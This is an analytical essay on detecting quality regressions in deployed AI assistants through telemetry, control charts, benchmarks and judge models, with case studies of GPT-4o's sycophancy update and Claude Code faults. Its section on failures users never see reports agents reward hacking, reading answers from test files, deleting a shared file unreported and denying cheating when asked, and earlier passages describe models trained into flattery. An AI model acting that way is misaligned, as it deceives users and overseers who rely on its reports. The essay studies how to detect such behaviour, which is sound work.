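| Users | No privacy noise | Company adds noise, ε = 0.1 | Company adds noise, ε = 1 | Device adds noise, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.098 |

Adding noise on the user's device protects people even if someone steals the company's records or the company breaks its promises. But it makes little sense for regenerations in a cloud product, because the server has to receive the user's request to produce another version. It suits events that would not otherwise be sent to the server, such as copying an answer.

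### Users missing from the data

Some users never enter the data. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. For safety investigations, they also ran Clio on some API traffic but excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. The 2026 pilot used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and its Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Under terms Anthropic introduced in August 2025, users of the Free, Pro and Max plans decide whether the company may train on their data, and it keeps the data for five years if they agree (Plushcap, 2025).

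These gaps can make the overall correction rate very uncertain. Suppose that 40% of responses go to customers whose text the company can't classify, and that the correction rate among everyone else is 8%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 4.8% to 44.8%. Large businesses may use other features and work on harder tasks, so their rate may differ from everyone else's, though most analysts would assume the two are similar. The chart would also not show a fault in a feature that only these businesses use.

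A stable difference between users who share telemetry and users who opt out does little harm to a control chart, but a change in who opts out is more serious. Suppose half of all turns come from demanding users, who correct the model in 12% of turns, and the rest come from users who do so in 6%, for an overall rate of 9%. If a new consent screen leads a third of the demanding users to opt out, the measured rate falls to 8.4%. At 10,000 turns a day, this is a fall of two standard errors, and a CUSUM chart would soon signal an improvement even though the model's behavior had not changed.

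To detect such shifts, the provider can compare users who opted in with those who opted out on signals that require only counting, if its terms allow it to count events for everyone. If regenerations rise only among users who opted out, the correction chart is probably missing a fault. Business customers can also chart the telemetry they export from Claude Code. A single customer has much less data than the provider but may notice a fault in its own setup that the provider can't see.

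If a company upgrades its correction classifier after deleting last year's conversations, it can't recompute the old baseline with the new classifier. Before retiring the old classifier, it should run both on the same conversations for a few weeks and measure the difference.

### Keeping a signal to its purpose

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, use it only in ways compatible with those purposes, and process no more than they require. A company that wants to monitor quality should therefore say so in its privacy notice and choose the lowest level of access that works. If it can detect a fault by counting regenerations, it will have difficulty justifying the classification of every conversation for the same purpose.

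According to a copy on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic's privacy policy effective July 8, 2026 applies where Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it decides why and how to process personal data. That includes consumer use and some of its work providing products to businesses. For Clio, Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations and that each published insight represents a diverse group of users.

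Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but a chart that shows only totals is not necessarily anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The guidelines warn that some techniques can recover facts about individuals from aggregate data, and they propose three tests: whether the data contain a combination of attributes unique to one person, whether someone could link the data to other records about that person, and whether the data support a specific and meaningful conclusion about someone. Dividing users by task, experience and programming language can easily produce a group with only one person, which would fail the first test.

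One way to apply the third test is to compute the result with and without a person's records and check whether the conclusion changes. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison. The guidelines also say that producing anonymous data is itself a use of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for it and must tell users.

These rules may change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on a plan to simplify data protection law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

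Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised a related objection to Claude Code's frustration counter. She told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question", no matter how simple the method that produced it. A signal collected for one purpose can move into other parts of a product in ways users don't expect or agree to. She compared this to older internet platforms, where small behavioral cues came to determine what people saw and how companies categorized them.

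Nothing in the leaked code showed that Anthropic had used the counter this way, but data collected for one purpose do get used for others. When Anthropic Insights reveals violations of the company's rules during research, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its safety team. For safety investigations, it drops Clio's minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorized employees may see them. Anthropic discloses these uses, and many people would accept them, but letting a frustration score influence someone's subscription price would be much harder to defend.

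The frustration counter would also be less useful for monitoring if a model were trained to lower it. The model might learn to placate people, and the count would fall even if the answers had not improved.

The strongest safeguard is to delete the data that would make other uses possible. A company can keep the daily total for each segment and delete the record of who swore. Nobody could later use the signal to judge an individual, even if the company's policy changed. But the analyst could no longer resample by user, so the company should calculate the standard error before deleting the records and store it with the total. For risk adjustment, it can keep separate totals for new and experienced users, as long as the groups are large enough.

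To learn whether users are leaving, a company has to recognize the same people for months. It can store only a code for each person and the weeks they were active, keep these records in a separate system, and block other teams from linking the codes to accounts. Users' privacy then depends on access controls, a fixed deletion date and an outside audit.

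## Investigating an alarm

When a chart signals, the team knows that a rate has moved but not why. It makes sense to do the cheap checks first:

| Step | What to check | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging | Whether the software still records the same events in the same way | A change in the measurement alone |
| 2. Record of changes | What changed shortly before the rate moved | Very little, but the step produces a list of suspects |
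| 3. Splits | The rate by model version, server type, client, language and task | A fault in only one of those groups, or a change in their mix |
| 4. Other signals | Corrections, interruptions, waiting times and costs | Causes that would also move those signals, such as slow servers |
| 5. Fixed tasks | Scores of the old and new versions on the same tasks | A loss of ability on those tasks |

In the example product with 10,000 responses a day, suppose Tuesday's regeneration rate is 5.8% instead of the usual 5%. That is 80 extra regenerations, or 3.7 standard errors.

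### Checking the logs and the dates

An app update may have started logging some clicks twice. The server keeps its own record of the responses it produced, so if that record contains no extra second versions, the problem is in the logging.

A change in the records can look like a change in the model. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and estimated that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower since February. Anthropic's Boris Cherny replied that a February update had hidden the reasoning from the interface without reducing it. But he also said that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in March, so both the records and the product had changed within a few weeks.

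The team then compares the start of the rise with a record of changes, which should include prompts, default settings and experiments as well as new models. Timing is weak evidence when changes are frequent. Of the 48 days from March 4 to April 20, 2026, 28 were within three days of a date on which Anthropic changed or reverted part of Claude Code, so more than half the time a false alarm would have fallen close enough to a change to seem explained by it. Causes can also overlap. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.6* (2026) records an incident of about an hour on the night of April 19, while a faulty system prompt was live, and either could have caused extra regenerations that night.

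### Splitting the rate

The team next divides Tuesday's responses in several ways:

| Group | Responses | Regeneration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server type A | 8,400 | 5.0% |
| Server type B | 1,600 | 10.0% |
| English | 7,000 | 5.8% |
| Other languages | 3,000 | 5.8% |

All 80 extra regenerations came from server type B, whose rate is about nine standard errors above normal. The rise is the same in both language groups, so language is probably not the cause. If the rate had risen equally in every group, the team would look for a shared cause, such as a new prompt. If the rate had not changed in any group, the overall rise would have to come from a change in the mix of groups.

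If the difference were smaller, the team would need to confirm it by checking the suspected group again on Wednesday's data. Among 40 groups in which nothing has changed, the highest will be about 2.2 standard errors above its baseline on average.

The labels used to split the data also have to be right. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that during one benchmark, Claude Fable 5 classed some science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the task to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response. An analyst who split the data by the model the user selected would have counted some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

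### Looking for a matching change elsewhere

Different faults affect different signals. Slow servers should increase waiting times and interruptions, while a model that forgets instructions should increase corrections. Signals that don't depend on users' opinions are especially useful. The bug that Anthropic introduced on March 26 repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which also prevented the system from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of stored work reused per request might have shown the bug directly, although VentureBeat reports that on March 6 Anthropic had also changed how long it stored such work.

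The model may have changed even if the other signals stay flat. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarizes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and most of the developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. The share of their work that projects accepted barely changed, perhaps because their tasks didn't need the stronger model or because they made up for the weaker one with extra effort. A chart of accepted work would not have shown that the model had been replaced.

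### Rolling back before the cause is known

These checks may take only a few hours, but finding the cause can take much longer. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the March bug. The team may therefore have to decide whether to undo a suspect change while it is still unsure of the cause.

Let q be the probability that the change caused the problem, H the daily harm if it did, and B the daily benefit of keeping it. If undoing the change costs little, the team should roll back when:

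q × H > B

For example, if a release saves users 50 hours of waiting a day (B), but a fault in it would cause them 200 hours of rework (H), the team should roll back once it thinks the release is more than 25% likely to be responsible. For an agent that deletes files, H is so large that one confirmed case may justify a rollback. If the release also fixes a security hole, B is large, and disabling only the suspect feature may be better.

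If the harm is moderate, the team can roll back a random half of users first. With 5,000 responses a day in each group, a fault that raises the regeneration rate by 0.8 percentage points would produce a difference between the groups of 1.8 standard errors on the first day and about three after three days. This gives much better evidence than rolling everyone back and watching the chart, because a false alarm usually goes away the next day and would make an unnecessary rollback appear to have worked.

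The team should keep a copy of the faulty version so that engineers can still reproduce the problem.

### Rerunning fixed tasks

Engineers can test a suspected change directly by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Like a standing benchmark, this comparison complements telemetry by holding the users and the mix of tasks constant, but it covers only what someone thought to test.

Anthropic's investigation shows both the value and the limits of this step. The company had tested the April system prompt for several weeks before release and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic reverted the prompt immediately.

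One of the unrelated changes that hid the March bug affected how Claude Code displays reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers missed the bug even when they tested the public version. A rerun should therefore copy the affected users' settings as well as their version, including whether telemetry was turned off. According to VentureBeat, Cherny said that turning off telemetry also turns off experiments, which can change how long Claude Code stores earlier work.

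Anthropic also had its models review the code changes that had caused the problem. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. An AI review of each suspect change takes so little effort that it can run alongside the tests.

Automatic scores can also miss a decline in quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software project maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real projects. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the original human solutions, but a model could clearly start writing worse code without failing more tests.

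Task sets also become less reliable over time. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI released a checked version of SWE-bench in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, and describes problems including tasks leaking into training data and errors in the reference answers. Leaks matter less when the same model runs the same tasks every day, because what it memorized in training doesn't change between runs, but they can make a new model look better than it is.

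### MarginLab's public tracker

MarginLab, an independent company, runs Claude Code every day on about 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In late January 2026, its tracker reported a statistically significant fall in the pass rate, from 58% to 54% over a month.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that one day's 50 runs must differ from the baseline by about 13.8 percentage points to be significant at the 95% level, and 1,400 runs by 2.3 points. With 650 runs, the margin is about 4 points, so a 4-point fall is borderline. That margin treats the 58% baseline as exact. If the baseline came from another 650 runs, the margin would be 5.4 points and the fall would not be significant. A 95% threshold is also loose for a chart checked daily, because it would produce a false alarm about every 20 days.

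Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, thought that much of the movement could come from the small sample and the single daily run, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five runs a day would give a daily margin of about 2.5 points. MarginLab agreed that the daily margins were too wide to be very useful, but said that even its 50 tasks would cost $100–150 a day at API prices. At the same price per run, Press's proposal would cost $3,000–9,000 a day, which is a lot for an outside group but affordable for a large AI company.

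Press also blamed some of the variation on overloaded servers. Other developers objected that if overload affects quality, users get worse answers, so a tracker should detect the effect. Several runs a day would show whether scores fall at busy times.

The usual margin may be too wide if the tasks are the same every day, because it is calculated as if each run were an independent draw with the same chance of success. In practice, some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose 20 of the 50 tasks always pass, 14 always fail and 16 pass half the time. The average is 56%, but only the last 16 tasks vary from day to day, so the daily margin is 7.8 points instead of 13.8. MarginLab could estimate the actual margin from its repeated runs.

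Anthropic did find a fault in Claude Code that month, which it had introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28. But those two days included only 100 runs. Even if the month's average came from just 650 runs, those 100 would have had to score 26 points lower to account for the whole fall.

The tracker also cannot easily separate changes in the model from changes in the software around it, because MarginLab always uses the latest Claude Code release, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. A second daily run with an old release would show whether the model or the software had changed. After each new model launches, MarginLab pauses the comparison to collect a new baseline, so a fault present at launch would become part of that baseline.

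The problems behind the complaints of spring 2026 were harder for the tracker to detect. On April 6, the developer StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal", although the lower reasoning effort and the March bug were both live that day. The bug required an idle hour, so a benchmark that works straight through its tasks would never trigger it. Lower effort had only a slight effect even in Anthropic's own tests, so the tracker could easily have missed that too. The April prompt was live for four days, which gave the tracker 200 runs and a margin of about 7 points.

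On another benchmark, BridgeMind's test of how often models make things up, Opus 4.6's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4% on the six tasks that two runs had in common. BridgeMind had announced a larger drop in accuracy on April 12, from 83.3% to 68.3%, which seemed to confirm the complaints. VentureBeat reports that the first of those figures came from six tasks and the second from 30.

### Having another model score real conversations

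A company can also have a second model, called a judge, score a random sample of real conversations each day, within its privacy rules. The judge can find bad answers that users didn't complain about, on tasks that no tester thought of. But the judge, like any classifier, may score differently after an update, and a server fault may affect the judge and the product at the same time.

Using several judges makes it easier to tell whether a judge caused the alarm. If only one judge's scores fall, that judge is the likely cause. *AI Coding Tool Benchmark* (Tran, 2026), for example, used three judges from different model families to compare nine Claude Code setups on a fixed version of the underlying model.

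The company can also have the judge rescore the same set of old, human-labeled conversations every week. Any change in those scores must come from the judge. For example, if the judge starts wrongly flagging 4% of acceptable responses instead of 3%, its flags on 1,000 stored acceptable responses will rise from about 30 to about 40. Someone can then read the responses whose scores changed.

People should also label some recent conversations, because old ones won't show how well the judge handles new kinds of answers. Suppose the judge flags 6% of the week's full sample. In a random 500 of those conversations, it flags 6.2% and people flag 4.4%. Subtracting the 1.8-point difference from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 4.2%. If the judge and the people disagree on 5% of conversations, the correction has a standard error of about 1 point, so with 500 labels this method detects only large errors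 in the judge.

### Failures that users never see

Users can't correct problems they don't notice, and they may not notice reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. In a real product, the user would see the free space and have no reason to object.

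Asking the agent about its behavior may not help. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Public complaints reveal some of this behavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports, reward hacking in 6.0% and tampering with tests in 1.2%. Users can notice a missing file much more easily than a weakened test, so cheating may not be rarer than destruction.

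Ordinary benchmarks can miss cheating too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how 22 models solved a set of cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the tasks honestly only 26.1% of the time. Some found published solutions online, and others read the answers from the test system's files. On a chart of pass rates, an increase in cheating would look like an improvement.

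Detecting such behavior requires standing tests that give agents a chance to cheat and record whether they do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that switched from Neon to Hydrogen could more than double the rate of cheating without any change in its correction rate.

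These rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, where they may have fewer opportunities. Gray Swan also tests models when they come out, so its results can't show the effect of a system prompt that a company changes a month later. The company has to run similar tests on its own product after every important change. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into programming tasks, so that software can identify cheating without human inspection or a judge, both of which can be unreliable.

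Such tests need many runs when cheating is rare. A company needs about 900 runs, or 36 of each scenario in a set of 25, for a rise in the cheating rate from 1% to 2% to equal three standard errors. It should also keep the tasks private, as Gray Swan does, so that they don't end up in training data.

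## Three recorded failures tested against the method

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three failures in deployed products: an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, a group of server faults at Anthropic that summer, and the Claude Code changes of spring 2026. None of these accounts includes daily telemetry, so any judgment about what a control chart would have shown is an inference. The worked examples below use invented traffic volumes and user reaction rates.

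There appears to be no public record of a control chart detecting a fault in an AI assistant from telemetry. The closest case is the Codex investigation that Tibo describes, in which models of hourly user retention gave some support to the finding that older hardware performed slightly worse. But the team built those models after public complaints had started the investigation, so the models helped locate a fault but did not detect the problem first.

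### GPT-4o, April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, three days after the rollout finished.

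The update reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so dilution was not the problem here. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

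Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen groups. It looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

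Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also says the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

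Complaint proxies could easily have improved under these conditions. Training had rewarded the model for answers like those that people rated highly, so a thumbs-down chart would have measured something the model had learned to avoid. People also have little reason to correct an answer that agrees with them. Even the return rate misleadingly suggested improvement. A chart of any of these signals might have crossed its limit in the favorable direction. The A/B test had already produced that result, and everyone took it as good news.

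Timing may have made this worse. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy the first compliment but be tired of compliments by the twentieth. An A/B test could check for this by charting ratings from people's first day with the new version separately from those in their second week. OpenAI has not said how long its test ran.

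After the release, a daily chart could have saved a day at most, because OpenAI acted on Sunday night. The two full days of monitoring before then were a Saturday and a Sunday, so an analyst would have had to compare them with earlier weekends or with users still on the old version.

A chart of a much narrower complaint might have done better. Some users probably told ChatGPT to stop praising them or to be more honest. Suppose this normally happens in one of every 10,000 user turns and the update doubled the rate. At 10 million turns a day, surely an underestimate for ChatGPT, the hourly count would rise from about 42 to 83, an increase of more than six standard errors. A chart could then have signaled within an hour of the full release.

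This signal might also have worked before the release. With 100,000 turns a day in the A/B test, the daily count would rise from 10 to 20, and a three-sigma chart would signal on about half the days. A test lasting a week would very probably have caught the increase.

OpenAI could also have used a second model to judge whether answers were flattering. If the judge flagged 5% of 1,000 conversations with the old version and 10% of 1,000 with the new one, the difference would be more than four standard errors. A chart of this rate is the one most likely to have prevented the release, because it could detect flattery even if no users objected to it.

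Both charts require someone to think of flattery as a category beforehand. OpenAI could have done so, since it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research projects on related behavior. But its release process had no test for sycophancy, and it added one only after the rollback.

The choice of baseline would have mattered too. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, and that by March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before. A chart with a March baseline could have detected the April change but not the earlier sycophancy, which would have been part of the baseline.

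### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's failure that summer came from the servers that run its models. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three faults that overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Main fixes | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | August 5 | September 4, with full rollout by September 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
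| Answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, or code with syntax errors | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not published |
| The software that picks the next word sometimes dropped the most likely one | August 25–26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published |

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics at the time did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass a test.

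Users noticed the problem first. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers by late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed community reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

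The quickest check for the misrouting would have been a count of short requests arriving at the long-conversation servers. That count should be close to zero, so it hardly needs control limits. A chart of it would have shown the fault on August 5, which was 24 days before a change in load balancing (how the system spreads requests over servers) made the misrouting much worse.

A regeneration chart for that group of servers would have added evidence that the answers were worse. The servers were for a feature that Anthropic had not yet launched, so they may have had no usable baseline. An analyst could instead have compared them with ordinary servers on the same day, using only short requests. In the earlier example of a million responses a day, a fault affected 0.8% of responses and doubled their regeneration rate. Charting the affected servers separately showed an increase of about 20 standard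 errors.

That figure is too optimistic for this fault, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. The 8,000 affected responses might have come from 400 people with 20 responses each. With a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same person, the rise shrinks to about 12 standard errors, which a Shewhart chart would still catch on the first day.

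Anthropic's figures are consistent with a lot of stickiness. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 45 requests. Active users make far more requests than that in a month, so independent misrouting would probably have reached most of them. The comparison is rough, because the 0.8% covers all Sonnet 4 requests and some Claude Code users mainly use other models.

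Concentrated harm also suggests counting unhappy people instead of unhappy responses. Suppose 50,000 people each receive 20 responses a day, and a fault affects every response to 400 of them. The analyst counts how many people regenerate at least five of their 20 responses:

| Regeneration rate among affected users | Shift in the overall rate | Shift in the number of people with five or more |
|---|---|---|
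| 5% (no fault) | none | none: about 129 people |
| 10% | 1.8 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |
| 20% | 5.5 standard errors | 13 standard errors |

The count of people is much more sensitive to a severe fault but slightly less sensitive to a mild one. Real users differ in their habits, so more than 129 would normally cross the threshold and the advantage would shrink. For sticky misrouting, I expect a chart by server to be the better alarm, with the count by user showing how badly the fault affected the people it reached.

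The stray characters would have been easier to detect, because software can recognize them without waiting for a user to react. Suppose one in 100,000 answers to English prompts normally contains unexplained Thai or Chinese characters, and the fault raised this to one in 10,000. At 100,000 such answers a day, the average daily count would rise from one to ten. The three-sigma chart for rare events described earlier signals at five, so it would have had about a 97% chance of signaling on the first day. Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on September 2, eight days after introducing it, and has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

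The word-selection fault would have been the hardest of the three to chart. It depended on how the servers grouped requests and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until engineers removed that workaround on August 26. The best candidate is a chart comparing Haiku 3.5 on Google's TPU chips, the hardware with the fault, with the same model on other hardware. But software that calls a model through the API has no regenerate button, so this chart might have had few user reactions to count.

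Short faults also produce few points on a daily chart. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had earlier reported serving bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which is two or three points. InfoQ also quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the company had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Outages make people retry, so baseline limits calculated from those weeks would have been too wide to be useful.

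Anthropic did get one strong signal when negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change. But the company had no clear way to connect reports with recent changes to its infrastructure, and the change looked routine. A control chart of those reports could hardly have signaled sooner. A record of changes beside the chart might have shortened the six days before the routing fix.

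Comparing platforms could have narrowed the search. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If Anthropic had been able to get comparable signals from those services, a decline confined to its own platform would have pointed to its servers rather than the model's weights.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three changes to the software around the model caused the Claude Code failure. Anthropic did not publish how much traffic each one affected. The last column below is an inference about where each change would have been easiest to see.

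| Change | Live | Best place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4–April 7 (34 days) | Corrections, compared with a random group kept on high effort |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26–April 10 (15 days) | Corrections and reuse of stored work in resumed sessions |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16–20 (4 days) | Corrections among users of the older models |

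Users noticed the decline soon after the first change, but Anthropic didn't publish its explanation until April 23, about seven weeks after that change. InfoQ points out that Anthropic's staff had missed the problems partly because they were using different builds from the public.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. A chart would mainly have measured how much that choice reduced quality. Suppose Claude Code had 100,000 user turns a day, with 5% from a random group kept on high effort, and the lower setting raised the correction rate from 9% to 9.5%. The daily difference would be about 1.2 standard errors, and a CUSUM chart would signal after about eight days on average, well before Anthropic reversed the change on day 34.

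Counting the users who switched back to high effort would have understated dissatisfaction with the medium default. Most people kept that default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but users told Anthropic they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

The idle-session bug best shows the value of splitting the data. Suppose resumed sessions accounted for 5% of turns and the bug raised their correction rate from 9% to 12%. At 100,000 turns a day, the overall rate would move by 1.7 standard errors, while the rate for resumed sessions alone would move by 7.4. Few analysts would think to split sessions by whether they had ever been idle for an hour, but the engineers who wrote the change knew it applied only to those sessions and could have named the segment when they shipped it.

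The word limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so that model had no baseline against which a chart could measure their effect. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also received the new prompt, and both had earlier user data to serve as a baseline. It is unknown how much the 3% drop on one evaluation would have changed user behavior. If corrections rose from 9% to 9.3% across 100,000 turns, the shift would be 3.3 standard errors with sampling error alone, but only 0.8 if the daily rate varied four times as much as sampling error predicts. In the second case, a CUSUM chart would need about two weeks to detect the shift, and the prompt was live for only four days. The broader evaluation was the better tool here, and it could have run before release.

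Public complaints did not reliably show when each fault started and stopped. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on the complaints on April 16, after Anthropic had fixed the first two faults and on the day it introduced the third. Fortune (2026) reported on April 24, by which time Anthropic had fixed all three, that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. The charts also lose data from users who cancel.

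Some of the affected work may have produced no user reactions. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who said that quality drops in automated pipelines go unnoticed until several tasks later. No user is there to correct or interrupt the agent, so a company would have to chart failed builds or tests instead.

Anthropic was already using its frustration dashboard by the week of the March 31 leak, when the lower effort setting and the idle-session bug were both live. Nothing public shows what the dashboard recorded. Neither Tangermann nor Scientific American gives any readings, and Anthropic doesn't mention the dashboard in its account of the failure. Measured frustration may have risen without anyone acting on it, or stayed within its usual range. Anthropic's remark that the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation fits either possibility.

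### The analysis of 6,852 session files

The most detailed public telemetry from this period is in AMD employee Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, 2026. Claude produced the report from one user's data, according to a copy posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

The share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterward. Interruptions and several measures of how the agent worked also rose. The bottom row is an estimate calculated from the report's percentages.

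| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Approximate number of tool calls | 16,000 | 109,000 | 97,000 | 13,000 |

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The report's study of word use covers 7,348 prompts before March 8 and 3,975 after. The rise in frustration is almost eight standard errors if the prompts are independent, and about four if sessions have about 30 prompts each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session. The early interruption rate is based on only about 15 interruptions, but the last period had roughly 145 in fewer tool calls.

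The cause of the change is much harder to establish. All the data come from one heavy user doing systems programming in long, autonomous sessions. That user ran one to three sessions at once in February, but five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. A person supervising ten agents may become frustrated even if each agent is as good as before.

The increase in parallel sessions explains the middle periods better than the first and last. By the estimates above, the agent made about 1,200 tool calls a day in the first period and 1,400 in the last, so the workload was similar. But by the last period the user had returned to supervising single sessions. Someone who no longer trusts an agent watches it more closely and probably stops it sooner, which could account for part of the twelvefold rise.

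The report's count of "stop hook" violations is weaker evidence. The hook was a script that looked for phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the agent to keep working. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user built it in response to the problem and added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list was fitted to the bad period. The frustration figures came from the user's prompts, so this objection does not apply to them directly. However, the report does not list the words that counted as frustration.

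The size of the increase depends heavily on which words are counted. A separate count in the same report used eleven negative words, mostly profanity and terms such as "broken" and "sloppy". Their frequency rose by about a fifth, from 1.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 words, compared with 68% for the frustration indicators. Some of the report's most striking changes are based on very few cases. Its 642% increase in the word "simplest" works out to roughly three uses before March 8 and 18 after.

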